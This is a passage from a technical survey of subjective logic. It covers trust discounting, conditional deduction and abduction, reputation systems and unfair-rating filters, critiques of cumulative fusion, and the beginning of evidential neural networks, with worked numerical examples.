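When A discounts B's opinion about x, A's disbelief in B becomes uncertainty about x. The rule therefore treats a distrusted source as uninformative and does not reverse its statements.

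Jøsang gives the example of a judge who hears three witnesses, each with the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.5) about a claim. The judge trusts one witness, distrusts another and knows little about the third. Jøsang's later version of the rule multiplies B's belief masses by the projected probability of trust, P_T = b_T + a_T·u_T, instead of by b_T alone. The remaining mass becomes uncertainty. The two versions give the judge the following beliefs in the claim:

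| Witness | Judge's trust | Belief, 2001 rule | Belief, later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.855 |
| Distrusted | (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.045 |
| Little known | (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0.5) | 0.09 | 0.495 |

The judge's disbelief is zero in every case, so whatever isn't belief is uncertainty. Cumulative fusion of the three results gives a belief of 0.81 under the 2001 rule and 0.87 under the later rule.

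The versions of the discounting rule differ most when a witness is unknown. The 2001 rule gives such a witness almost no weight, whereas the later rule weights the witness by the base rate of trust. The later rule makes sense if the base rate comes from data on similar witnesses, but is harder to justify if the base rate is a default of one half. Trust networks apply discounting repeatedly along chains of recommendations, and critics have found cases in which it gives implausible numbers.

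### Deduction

Deduction derives an opinion about y from an opinion about x and two conditional opinions about y, one for when x is true and one for when x is false. For example, x could be "the patient is infected" and y "the test is positive". In an invented trial, 90 of 98 infected people and 2 of 98 uninfected people test positive. With W = 2, the conditional opinions are (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.96, 0.02). If 20% of patients are infected, the base rate of a positive test is also 20%, and the conditional opinions project to probabilities of 0.904 and 0.024.

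A doctor who has seen only the patient's symptoms has the opinion (0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) about infection. Kaplan, Şensoy and colleagues, in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, write the standard deduction rule for such cases as

ω_y = b_x·ω(y if x) + d_x·ω(y if not x) + u_x·ω(y if x is unknown)

The last term is the opinion about y that would follow from a vacuous opinion about x. Its projected probability is 0.2 × 0.904 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.2, the average of the two conditional probabilities weighted by the base rate of x. The rule then makes the uncertainty mass as large as possible while keeping belief and disbelief each at least the smaller of its two conditional values, which gives (0.02, 0.08, 0.90).

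The deduced belief in a positive test is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.372. The same weighted sum gives a disbelief of 0.256 and an uncertainty of 0.372. The projected probability is 0.446, as in ordinary probability theory.

Maximising the uncertainty in the last term is a convention, and Kaplan and colleagues found that it distorts the result. They simulated agents who estimated x from 10 observations and each conditional probability from 100. Standard deduction overstated the standard deviation of its errors. An alternative that matches the mean and variance, as in the product of Betas above, predicted this standard deviation accurately. In the medical example, the alternative gives an uncertainty mass of 0.30 instead of 0.37.

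Standard deduction can give less uncertainty than the alternative. This did not happen in any of the cases that Kaplan and colleagues plotted, but they had no proof that it never would. For example, if the doctor left the base rate of a positive test at the default of one half, standard deduction would give an uncertainty mass of 0.16, while the alternative would still give 0.30. An inconsistent base rate can therefore make the standard result overconfident.

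### Abduction and the subjective Bayes' theorem

Trials measure how often infected people test positive, but a patient who tests positive wants to know the probability of infection. Inferring that probability from the trial results means reasoning against the direction of the measured conditionals, which is called abduction. Ignoring how common the infection is when doing so is called the base rate fallacy. *Conditional Reasoning with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2008) describes a test that detects 99.99% of infections and gives a false positive for 0.1% of uninfected people. A positive result implies a 91% probability of infection if 1% of the population is infected, but only a 9% probability if 0.01% is infected.

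Jøsang inverts conditional opinions in two steps. He first calculates the projected probability by Bayes' theorem:

P(x if y) = a_x·P(y if x) / [a_x·P(y if x) + (1 − a_x)·P(y if not x)]

For the 98-person groups, this is 0.2 × 0.904 / 0.2 = 0.904. Many opinions have this projected probability, so he chooses the one with the most uncertainty. With two outcomes, its uncertainty mass is the smaller of P/a_x and (1 − P)/(1 − a_x), which is 0.096 / 0.8 = 0.12 here. The resulting opinion about infection is (0.88, 0, 0.12, 0.2). If the test result is itself unclear, as with a faint line on a strip, deduction with the inverted conditionals gives the opinion about infection.

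This uncertainty mass does not depend directly on the number of trial participants. Any trial with the same projected probabilities would give 0.12. With Jøsang's more accurate test, a positive result gives (0.91, 0, 0.09) in the first population and (0.09, 0, 0.91) in the second. The second opinion is almost vacuous, although all its inputs were exact. Reading u as a measure of missing data can therefore be misleading, because here it measures how much of the conclusion the base rate can account for.

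Jøsang considers this information useful and illustrates it with a military example. Analysts watch a neighbouring country's troops and have no uncertainty about their observations or their conditionals. The most likely conclusion, at 54%, is that the country plans no attack. The corresponding opinion has no belief mass on peace, 0.16 on a minor operation, 0.07 on an invasion and 0.77 on uncertainty. In Jøsang's view, the probability alone hides that the only firm evidence points towards aggression. He has a point, since the troop movements lowered the probability of peace from its base rate of 70%. But an analyst would be wrong to take the 0.77 as a sign that more observations are needed.

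A 2014 method by Jøsang and Francesco Sambo addresses part of the problem. *Subjective Networks*, by Ivanovska, Jøsang and colleagues, explains that the method starts from the maximum uncertainty and adjusts it according to the average uncertainty of the original conditionals and the two variables' relevance to each other. Jøsang later called the inversion of conditional opinions the subjective Bayes' theorem. The projected probabilities still come from the ordinary theorem, and the uncertainty comes from what Ivanovska and colleagues call a heuristic procedure.

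### Subjective networks

A Bayesian network extends this reasoning to many variables. It is a diagram with arrows from parent variables to the variables that depend directly on them, and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Ivanovska and colleagues replace these probabilities with opinions. In their example, diabetes has arrows to obesity, old age, family history and past episodes of high blood sugar. The opinions about family history and past episodes can be more uncertain because they rely on memory or old records.

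They also describe a fused network, with separate conditional opinions for each arrow. An analyst may be able to judge the risk of attack from troop movements and from political relations separately, but not from every combination of the two. Each line of evidence then gets its own opinion about an attack, and a fusion operator combines these opinions. This requires less information, but the projected probabilities may no longer form a single Bayesian network.

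Standard algorithms can calculate the projected probabilities in the first kind of network, but these don't determine the uncertainty, because infinitely many opinions share the same projected probabilities. Ivanovska and colleagues propose treating every row of every table as a Dirichlet distribution and deriving the target variable's distribution from them. The result is generally not a Dirichlet distribution, so they approximate it with one that has the same mean and a similar variance. If some of the evidence concerns effects of the target, such as symptoms of a disease, the calculation requires numerical integration over all the distributions in the network, which is feasible only for very small networks. By 2018, Cerutti and colleagues could match the accuracy of specialised methods on networks with at most one path between any two variables, and could also handle more general programs.

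Spreading the reasoning across several agents can also make the result too uncertain or too certain. Kaplan and colleagues describe an agent A who knows that x is true but knows nothing about how y depends on x, and an agent B who knows the dependence exactly but nothing about x. If they fuse their opinions first and then deduce, they become certain of y. If each deduces separately, both opinions about y are vacuous, and so is their fusion. The opposite error occurs when many agents use the same conditional opinions. Cumulative fusion treats their conclusions as independent although they are not, so the uncertainty falls towards zero as more agents join.

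## Reputation scores and trust between agents (2002 to now)

Trust discounting requires an opinion about the source, and online marketplaces collect the data for one, because buyers and sellers rate each other after each sale. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turned these ratings into a Beta distribution. A seller with r positive and s negative ratings has the distribution Beta(r + 1, s + 1), and the seller's score is its mean:

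score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A seller with eight positive and two negative ratings scores 9/12, or 0.75. This is the projected probability of the opinion (0.667, 0.167, 0.167, 0.5), with the usual prior weight of 2. A seller with no ratings scores 0.5, and a seller with a single positive rating scores only 0.67. A plain percentage would rank the seller with one rating, at 100% positive, above the seller with ten, at 80%.

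A rating can also be partly positive. The buyer enters a value v between −1 and 1, and the system adds w(1 + v)/2 to r and w(1 − v)/2 to s, where w is the weight of the transaction. If w rises with the price, a seller can't build a good reputation through trivial sales and then use it to cheat on a large one. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had obtained good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales.

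Two totals can't distinguish some patterns of ratings. Ten three-star ratings give r = s = 5, and so do five one-star ratings combined with five five-star ratings. A later version of the system uses a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter for each rating level, so it can distinguish the two cases.

### Old ratings and the raters' own reputations

Sellers can change their behaviour, so the system can give recent ratings more weight. Before adding a new rating, it multiplies the existing r and s by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. A rating followed by k others then counts λ^k times as much as the latest one.

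In one of Jøsang and Ismail's examples, a seller receives 25 positive ratings and then 25 negative ones. Without forgetting, it takes all 25 negative ratings to bring the score back to 0.5. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, the score drops below 0.5 after seven negative ratings and ends at 0.14. Forgetting also limits certainty. At this λ, the discounted ratings never add up to more than ten, so the uncertainty mass stays above 0.17 and even a perfect seller can't score more than 0.92.

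Jøsang and Ismail also discount each rating by the rater's own reputation, using the 2001 rule. A positive rating from a member with eight positive and two negative ratings counts as 0.57 of a rating. One from a member with three of each counts as 0.29, and one from a newcomer counts as zero. If all members start without ratings, nobody can gain a reputation under this rule. The later discounting rule avoids this by giving newcomers the base rate of trust. Both rules assume that people who trade honestly also rate honestly.

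### Unfair ratings

A seller with two positive and eight negative ratings scores 0.25 and would gain by opening a new account, which scores 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail assume that authentication prevents this. But the seller could still ask friends for ten positive ratings, which would raise the score to 0.59 if the system gave them full weight.

In 2004, Andrew Whitby, Jøsang and Jadwiga Indulska proposed a filter for such ratings. It builds a Beta distribution from each rater's reports. If the seller's overall score lies in an extreme tail of that distribution, the filter removes the rater and recalculates the score from the rest. For example, a buyer who reports seven good transactions and one bad one has the distribution Beta(8, 2). With 1% tails, the filter removes this buyer if the seller's overall score is below 0.46 or above 0.98. The method works only if a clear majority of the ratings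 are fair, because otherwise it may remove the honest raters.

Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015), in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, objected to discarding ratings because they deviate. They proved that if recommenders do not collude, a user can evaluate each recommendation separately and combine the results by multiplying probabilities. A recommendation that conflicts with strong evidence then has little effect, so the user does not need to remove it.

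In one of their simulations, a seller's quality lies in one of ten equal ranges, and each recommender names the correct range half the time and one of the other nine at random otherwise. If two recommenders name the lowest range, it has a probability of 90% and the eighth range has 1%. If a third recommender then names the eighth, a filter that rejects anything below 5% discards that recommendation, and the user remains 90% confident in the lowest range. Bayes' theorem would instead lower the probability of the lowest range to 83% and raise that of the eighth to 9%.

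Filtering does the most harm when the first two recommenders agree on a wrong range, which happens in one case out of 36. The filter then rejects correct recommendations as improbable, and the probability of the true range shrinks exponentially as more recommendations arrive. On average over 10,000 simulated runs, users who filtered earned only slightly less than those who did not, and both groups earned far more than users who ignored recommendations.

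The proof does not cover colluding recommenders, whom a marketplace has most reason to fear. Muller and colleagues still advise against using simple filters to counter collusion, because a large enough coalition can make its own ratings the norm. They prefer clustering algorithms that look for coalitions directly. They acknowledge that filtering improved the beta reputation system, which otherwise accepts ratings as given. Their own alternative requires an estimate of how often each recommender is right, and their simulation supplied this figure instead of estimating it.

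In *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005) estimate each rater's accuracy from their past advice. Their model, TRAVOS, finds the rater's earlier opinions that were similar to the current one and counts how many of the transactions that followed succeeded. Suppose the rater's score for a seller is between 0.8 and 1, and nine of the ten transactions after earlier opinions in this range succeeded. The resulting distribution, Beta(10, 2), has 68% of its probability between 0.8 and 1, and TRAVOS uses this figure as the rater's accuracy. With four successes, the accuracy would be 0.2%. TRAVOS then moves the opinions of inaccurate raters towards the uniform distribution before adding up the evidence. A rater with no history gets an accuracy of 20%, the width of the range, so the method doesn't distinguish honest newcomers from dishonest ones.

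### Does conflicting evidence reduce certainty?

In Jøsang's calculus, four ratings give the same uncertainty mass whether they agree or not. Wang and Singh (2007), in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, consider this a mistake. They define certainty as the distance of the Beta density f from the uniform one:

c = ½ ∫ |f(p) − 1| dp, with p running from 0 to 1

The result is 0 for a flat distribution and approaches 1 as the distribution narrows to a single value.

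| Positive and negative ratings | c | 1 − u, with W = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

Wang and Singh give 0.80 for Jøsang's certainty because they use an early version of his formula with a prior weight of 1, but this doesn't change their objection. The objection has a statistical basis, since the standard deviation is 0.14 after four positive ratings and 0.19 after two positive and two negative, so the split record leaves more doubt about the seller's true rate of success. However, their measure merges two problems that Jøsang's later measures, vacuity and dissonance, keep separate. A single positive rating gives c = 0.25, close to the 0.29 for two positive and two negative, although the first seller has a short record and the second a mixed one.

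Wang and Singh (2010), in *Evidence-Based Trust*, tested the measures on five Amazon sellers of the *Slumdog Millionaire* soundtrack, using each seller's earlier ratings to predict the next one. Their method had the lowest average error for every seller. For the first seller, the error was 0.39, compared with 0.47 for Amazon's average rating and 0.56 for Jøsang's method. But they used the belief mass alone as the prediction, while Jøsang's calculus would use the projected probability, which is higher. Since the sellers had high ratings, using the belief mass probably put his method at a disadvantage.

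### Trust networks

Someone may be a good mechanic but a poor judge of other mechanics. In the slides for *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains*, Jøsang made a similar distinction for the cryptographic keys used to verify digital signatures, separating trust that a key belongs to its supposed owner from trust in that owner's recommendations. More generally, functional trust is trust in someone to do the job, and referral trust is trust in someone to recommend others. In a chain of recommendations, the last link is functional trust and all the earlier links are referral trust.

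Suppose Alice wants to hire Dan, a mechanic she doesn't know. Bob and Clara both recommend him, and each has the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2), equivalent to eight good repairs. Alice's referral trust in each of them has a projected probability of 0.9. Discounting turns each recommendation into (0.72, 0, 0.28), equivalent to 5.1 good repairs. Cumulative fusion of the two parallel paths gives 10.3 good repairs, or the opinion (0.84, 0, 0.16).

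This is reasonable if Bob and Clara hired Dan on different occasions. But if neither has met him and both are repeating what Eve told them about her eight repairs, Alice ends up less uncertain than Eve, the only person with any experience of Dan. If Alice knew about Eve, she could use averaging fusion, which would leave her opinion at (0.72, 0, 0.28). *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) compares this situation to a jury whose members all heard the same testimony.

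For larger networks, Jøsang's trust network analysis removes the most uncertain paths until the rest form a simple arrangement of chains and parallel branches. *Optimal trust network analysis with subjective logic* describes an alternative that keeps every path and splits the shared links. The two methods gave equal results in simulation. Neither helps if Bob and Clara present Eve's experience as their own, because the shared link is then missing from the network. For either method to work, they would have to pass on her opinion under her name.

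### Revising trust when sources disagree

Conflicting advice can be a reason to trust the advisers less. Jøsang and colleagues describe a traveller, Alice, who wants to eat where the locals do. Bob, a local, recommends a restaurant called Xylo. Clark, another traveller, says it was very bad and had no locals. Alice knows neither man but assumes that people like them usually give good advice.

Their method first discounts both opinions and then calculates the degree of conflict:

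DC = PD × (1 − u_B) × (1 − u_C)

PD is the difference between the two projected probabilities, and u_B and u_C are the uncertainty masses of the discounted opinions. DC is therefore small when both opinions are uncertain. The method divides the reduction in trust between Bob and Clark in proportion to uncertainty, so Bob's share is u_B / (u_B + u_C). It multiplies Alice's belief and uncertainty about Bob's trustworthiness by one minus the product of DC and his share, and adds the mass removed to disbelief. It does the same for Clark, using his share.

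Suppose Alice has no evidence about either man and a base rate of trust of 0.9. Bob's opinion of the restaurant is (0.9, 0, 0.1) and Clark's is (0, 0.7, 0.3). With a base rate of 0.5 for a good restaurant, the degree of conflict is 0.37. Revising her trust lowers its projected value from 0.90 to 0.79 for Bob and to 0.68 for Clark. When she discounts and averages their opinions again, the projected probability that the restaurant is good barely changes, from 0.66 to 0.64, but her uncertainty mass rises from 0.25 to 0.37.

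Clark loses more trust than Bob only because he admitted more doubt, so the same rule would benefit a confident liar. Jøsang and colleagues tested the rule with simulated advisers by measuring the correlation between the error in an adviser's opinion and the size of the trust revision. The correlation was 0.33 for two random advisers. When one adviser was right 10% of the time and the other 90%, it was 0.77 for the worse adviser and −0.05 for the better one, so the revisions did not help identify the better adviser's occasional errors.

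They recommend revision only if the sources observed the same thing at the same time, because short random samples can differ by chance and a restaurant can get worse between two visits. The method still lowers trust when sources disagree, which is close to what Muller and colleagues called a fallacy in the same year. Tim Muller co-wrote both papers. One method that Muller and colleagues criticised was a 2013 trust revision system by Murat Şensoy, Lance Kaplan and others. In 2018, Şensoy and Kaplan introduced the first evidential network with a third author.

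### Annotators as sources

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when several people label the same training example. They usually take a majority vote, which discards the disagreement. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) instead treats each label as an opinion. An annotator who labels an image "cat" with an uncertainty of 0.2 has a belief mass of 0.8 on cat. If the annotator's reliability is 0.5, discounting lowers the belief to 0.4 and raises the uncertainty to 0.6. Cumulative fusion then combines the annotators' opinions into one target for the image, and a neural network learns to predict the target's belief masses and uncertainty mass. If all the annotators are fully confident and reliable, the uncertainty mass is zero and the target is the proportion of votes for each class.

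The conversion to a Dirichlet distribution is inconsistent for more than two classes, because it uses a prior weight of 2 for the evidence but K, the number of classes, for the base rates. For example, if five classes have equal base rates, one class has a belief mass of 0.5 and the uncertainty mass is 0.5, then the projected probability of that class is 0.6, but its mean under the Dirichlet distribution is 0.43.

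Vasilakes and colleagues first tested how well the combined opinions of ten simulated annotators recovered the true labels. When they varied the annotators' reliability, the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.80 for their method and 0.60 for majority voting. Much of this advantage came from knowing which annotators were unreliable. After they removed those annotators, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.87 for their method and 0.84 for majority voting.

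They then trained networks on four real datasets: photographs (CIFAR-10S), sentences about medical causes and treatments (MRE), chatbot conversations that may contain abuse (ConvAbuse), and pairs of sentences in which the first may imply the second (RTE). The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Annotators per example | Majority vote | Proportions of votes | Subjective logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S | 6 | 0.645 | 0.661 | 0.649 |
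| MRE | 15 | 0.749 | 0.751 | 0.757 |
| ConvAbuse | 8 | 0.886 | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| RTE | 10 | 0.605 | 0.611 | 0.588 |

Training on the proportions of votes, which needs no subjective logic, did better on three of the four datasets. For CIFAR-10S, the proportions also included the probabilities that annotators gave for their own labels. Vasilakes and colleagues call the results mixed and point out that none of the datasets combines disagreement, confidence and reliability. The real datasets therefore lacked much of the information that had helped in the simulations.

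## Objections to subjective logic as a way to combine evidence (2014 to now)

Trust networks and models of annotators both discount opinions and fuse them, and critics have questioned both operations. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues concluded in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* (2014) that they could not recommend subjective logic for fusion. In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone accepted the fusion rule but replaced the discounting rule.

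### Opinions as belief intervals

Dezert and colleagues argue that an opinion is only a new name for an interval from Shafer's theory. In that theory, the belief in x is a lower bound on the probability of x, and one minus the belief in its negation is an upper bound. The opinion (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) is therefore the interval from 0.1 to 0.6. One of its three masses is also redundant, because they sum to one. Jøsang had already acknowledged both points in *Belief Calculus* (2006). He kept the redundant number because it shortens the operators' formulas.

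But the interval leaves out the base rate, so it doesn't determine a projected probability. Dezert and colleagues are right that two bounds can't determine the shape of a distribution either. In the Ellsberg urn, for example, translating the bounds into a Beta distribution gives weight to impossible proportions of black balls.

Dezert and colleagues also criticise how Jøsang reduces a mass function over several states to an opinion about one of them. In their three-state example, splitting each mass equally among its states gives state A a probability of 0.30. The simple opinion about A, (0.10, 0.40, 0.50), projects to only 0.27 with a base rate of 1/3. Jøsang's "normal" method corrects this by moving 0.05 from uncertainty to belief, a step they consider unjustified. They instead reduce the uncertainty in proportion to the fall in Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness, when three states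 become two, which gives (0.21, 0.51, 0.28).

Their alternative has a worse flaw, because it turns complete ignorance about three states into partial belief and disbelief about one of them. When all the mass is on the whole set, it gives (0.14, 0.28, 0.58). Jøsang notes that the masses of multinomial opinions need no adjustment, so the original problem doesn't arise for them.

### Credit for agreement

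The most serious objection is to how cumulative fusion handles agreement. When two sources have beliefs b₁ and b₂ in x, Dempster's rule counts three products towards x: b₁·b₂, b₁·u₂ and u₁·b₂. Cumulative fusion leaves out b₁·b₂, the product of the two agreeing beliefs. Dezert and colleagues call this illogical because the rule treats agreement the same way as contradiction. They had also questioned Dempster's rule in earlier papers, but they still expect a fusion rule to count this product towards x.

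Cumulative fusion does not work by multiplying beliefs, however. It adds evidence, and the evidence for x is proportional to b/u:

b/u = b₁/u₁ + b₂/u₂

The products b₁·u₂ and u₁·b₂ appear only when one puts the right-hand side over a common denominator. Adding b₁·b₂ would create evidence that neither source had.

Suppose two sources both have the opinion (0.5, 0, 0.5), which for W = 2 means that each has observed x happen twice. Cumulative fusion gives a belief of 0.667, the correct value for four observations, but Dempster's rule gives 0.75, the value for six observations. The difference grows with the evidence. *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* (Jøsang, 2006) describes two sensors, each of which has registered 198 correct parts and no faulty ones. Cumulative fusion gives the opinion for 396 correct parts, while Dempster's rule lowers the uncertainty mass to 0.0001, which would require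 19,998 correct parts.

Dempster's rule gives the right result in other situations. Suppose two witnesses both report x, and each independently has a 50% chance of being reliable. If an unreliable witness's report carries no information, the belief in x should be 0.75, the probability that at least one witness is reliable.

If one source only repeats the other, the belief should stay at 0.5, so neither rule is right. Averaging fusion keeps it at 0.5. So does the cautious rule, which *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) introduced for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap.

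Dempster's rule can also give results that few people would accept. In an example by Lotfi Zadeh, one witness to a murder assigns 0.99 to Peter and 0.01 to Paul, and another assigns 0.99 to Mary and 0.01 to Paul. Dempster's rule makes Paul's guilt certain, while cumulative fusion gives Peter and Mary 0.495 each and Paul 0.01. Jøsang finds the second result more natural, though he concedes that the choice of rule is less clear than for the sensors. Neither witness's opinion has any uncertainty mass, so cumulative fusion just averages the two, on the assumption that the witnesses deserve equal weight.

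Jøsang later distinguished the rules more sharply. In *Multi-Agent Preference Combination using Subjective Logic* (2011), he uses constraint fusion, the counterpart of Dempster's rule, for people who have made up their minds and need to choose together, and says that this must not be confused with fusing evidence. The example of the two witnesses suggests that this restriction is too narrow. In *Categories of Belief Fusion* (2018), Jøsang argues more generally that no single method suits every situation, so the analyst must understand the situation before choosing one. This answers the charge of illogicality but leaves a practical difficulty, since an expert who gives the opinion (0.5, 0, 0.5) may not know whether the 0.5 represents two observations or a 50% chance of being right.

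### Changes in the Beta translation

Dezert and colleagues list three formulas for turning an opinion into a Beta(α, β) distribution and ask which is correct. The results for the opinion (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) are:

| Version | α | β | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 + b/u | 1 + d/u | Beta(4, 2) | Beta(4, 2) |
| 2001 | 2a + 2b/u | 2(1 − a) + 2d/u | Beta(7, 3) | Beta(6.4, 3.6) |
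| 2013 draft, with W = 2 | 1 + W·b/u | 1 + W·d/u | Beta(7, 3) | Beta(7, 3) |

The opinion's projected probability is 0.70 with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.64 with a base rate of 0.2. Only the 2001 formula matches both. The 1997 formula gives a mean of 0.67, which doesn't fit the later definition of projected probability. The 2013 formula agrees with the 2001 formula when W is 2 and the base rate is 0.5, although Dezert and colleagues present them as contradictory.

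The critics are right that a Beta distribution alone doesn't determine an opinion. Beta(7, 3) corresponds to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) with a base rate of 0.5, but to (0.66, 0.14, 0.2) with a base rate of 0.2. Jøsang removes the ambiguity by recording the base rate separately from the observations.

Škorić and colleagues tried to derive the translation from four requirements. If p and n are the amounts of evidence for and against, then b/d must equal p/n, the masses must sum to one, u must be 1 when there is no evidence, and u must approach 0 as the evidence grows. According to their theorem, these leave only

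(b, d, u) = (p, n, c) / (p + n + c)

where c is a positive constant, the prior weight W. The proof has a gap, because u = 1 / (1 + p + n)² also meets all four requirements. The formula does follow if, as Jøsang required, the projected probability must also equal the mean of the Beta distribution for every base rate. Only the value of W is then open. Cumulative fusion of two given opinions doesn't depend on W, so changing W alters the Beta distribution but not the fused masses.

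Dezert and colleagues also object to fusing opinions with different base rates. If the base rate is the share of possible states in which x is true, sources with different base rates disagree about what the states are. Jøsang avoided this in 2006 by requiring the sources to use the same base rates. If the base rate is instead a prior probability, sources may reasonably disagree about it, but the usual way of combining their values is questionable. For example, the formula that Vasilakes and colleagues use gives more weight to the base rates of sources with more evidence, but a source that has made more observations didn't necessarily start with a better prior.

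### Discounting before or after fusion

Škorić and colleagues object that cumulative fusion adds evidence while the 2001 discounting rule multiplies masses, so the order of the two operations affects the result. In their example, Bob tests whether chocolate has medicinal qualities on Monday and forms the opinion (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Independent tests on Tuesday give him the opinion (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Alice's opinion of Bob as an adviser is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3).

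| Alice's calculation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount each opinion, then fuse | 0.314 | 0.341 | 0.345 |
| Fuse the opinions, then discount | 0.227 | 0.324 | 0.449 |

Converting the opinions into observations shows why the results differ. With W = 2, Monday's tests are worth 18 observations and Tuesday's 4.7. Separate discounting reduces these to 2.35 and 1.45, so Monday's tests keep 13% of their weight and Tuesday's keep 31%, which gives Tuesday's more favourable results too much influence. The total of 3.8 observations is also too high, since only 2.5 remain if Alice fuses first. Škorić and colleagues call this double counting, because Alice uses her opinion of Bob twice although it comes from a single body of experience. Subjective logic already requires her to fuse first, so that each opinion is used only once.

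The discounting rule also limits how much evidence Alice can accept. If P and N are her good and bad experiences with Bob's advice, and p and n are his observations for and against a claim, her evidence for the claim is

2·P·p / [(N + 2)(p + n + 2) + 2·P]

Suppose Alice has had ten good experiences with Bob and no bad ones. Ten favourable observations by Bob then count as 4.5 for her, 100 count as 8.9 and 1,000 count as 9.9. His observations can never count for more than ten, the number of her own good experiences with him. Škorić and colleagues put the limit at a quarter of that number because of an algebra error, but they are right that most of a well-informed adviser's evidence is lost.

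A limit may be reasonable, though. If Alice isn't sure that Bob is reliable, she shouldn't become certain however many tests he reports. A 2013 proposal by Federico Cerutti and three co-authors requires that if Bob is certain that a claim is true, Alice's opinion of the claim should equal her opinion of Bob.

### Networks with repeated links

In some networks, at least one opinion has to be used more than once. Suppose Carol trusts Dave and Erin. Both can vouch for Frank, and Dave can also vouch for Erin. Carol can reach Frank through Dave, through Erin, or through Dave and then Erin. Her trust in Dave appears in two of these paths, and so does Erin's trust in Frank. Factoring out either one leaves the other repeated.

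Removing Dave's opinion of Erin loses information. Škorić and colleagues point out that splitting the shared links works only if the network has no loops. If two people vouch for each other, repeated substitution keeps counting the same opinions.

### Discounting the evidence

Škorić and colleagues instead multiply the adviser's evidence by a factor g between 0 and 1, and call the result evidence-based subjective logic. For example, g can be Alice's belief in Bob, which is 0.6 in the chocolate example. Bob's 9.3 favourable and 13.3 unfavourable observations then become 5.6 and 8, and Alice's opinion is (0.36, 0.51, 0.13) in either order. In a network, an opinion about an intermediary only determines how much of the next person's evidence counts, so using that opinion twice doesn't add the evidence behind it to the total.

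The new rule is not associative, so the result for a chain depends on how one groups the links. Suppose Alice has a belief of 0.8 in Bob and Bob has the same belief in Carol, each based on eight good experiences. Carol has made 100 observations. If her evidence passes through Bob, he reduces it to 80 observations and Alice reduces those to 64. If everyone publishes their opinions, Alice can first calculate her trust in Carol. She reduces Bob's eight experiences to 6.4, which gives a belief of 0.76, so she accepts 76 of Carol's observations. Škorić and colleagues consider this difference harmless because evidence flows in a definite direction. They assume that opinions are public, which leads to 76.

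They compared the two rules on a seven-person network containing the same arrangement as Carol's. For the old rule, they removed the link that causes the repetition. The table gives the favourable and unfavourable evidence that reaches the first person when g equals belief.

| Last person's observations | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 0.03 and 0.28 | 4.2 and 37.5 |
| 10 and 900 | 0.004 and 0.32 | 4.2 and 375 |
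| 10,000 and 0, with 10,000 good experiences on every link | 1,999 and 0 | 9,998 and 0 |

When the last person's unfavourable observations rise tenfold, the unfavourable evidence reaching the first person also rises tenfold under the new rule, but by only 12% under the old one.

However, the new rule can make weak trust almost irrelevant. In the case with 10 and 90 observations, the first person's belief in the second is 0.57. Lowering it to 0.01 would still give about 4.2 and 37.5 observations, because several people further along have had 500 good experiences with the next person, and even a small fraction of 500 produces nearly full belief. Under the old rule, the evidence would shrink roughly in proportion to the first person's belief. Škorić and colleagues warn that opinions close to full belief can overwhelm direct experience in a loop, but they left tests against deliberate attacks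 to later work.

They also applied the method to 44,796 interactions between users of Tribler, a file-sharing program, counting uploads as positive evidence and downloads as negative. They grouped the 10,364 users into 200 clusters. The new rule reached a stable result after 47 rounds of calculation. The old rule, with no links removed, had not met the stopping criterion after 1,000 rounds. There were no correct trust values to compare the results with, so the experiment supports the method's practicality but could not test its accuracy.

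### Later use

*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still gives the 2001 discounting rule as subjective logic's discounting operator. *Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks* (2019), which presents a variant called 3VSL, notes that standard opinions always contain two units of "uncertain evidence", the prior weight. This is also true after discounting, so a discounted opinion does not show whether its uncertainty comes from distrust or from a lack of observations.

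Double counting does not affect every application. When Vasilakes and colleagues combine labels, each annotator labels an image once, so the calculation for that image uses each reliability opinion only once. Double counting would occur if an annotator labelled the same image twice and the system discounted the two labels separately. *PaTAS* (2025), a framework for tracking trust through neural networks, chooses a fusion operator based on whether the sources are correlated. Discounting can create such a correlation, because two independent opinions become dependent when they pass through the same intermediary.

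## The first evidential network (2018)

Sensoy and colleagues trained a neural network to produce an opinion directly from an image, whereas an opinion in a trust network starts from someone's observations. The neural network has no count of outcomes to convert into evidence, so the training loss largely determines how much evidence it outputs and what that amount means.

### From scores to an opinion

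Up to its last layer, the network is an ordinary image classifier. There, Sensoy and colleagues replace softmax with ReLU, so no output can be negative. They read the K outputs as evidence, e₁ to e_K, one number for each class. The rest is arithmetic:

α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ_k α_k

b_k = e_k / S, u = K / S, p_k = α_k / S

The α_k are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, whose mean gives the predicted probability p_k of each class k. One forward pass produces all these numbers.

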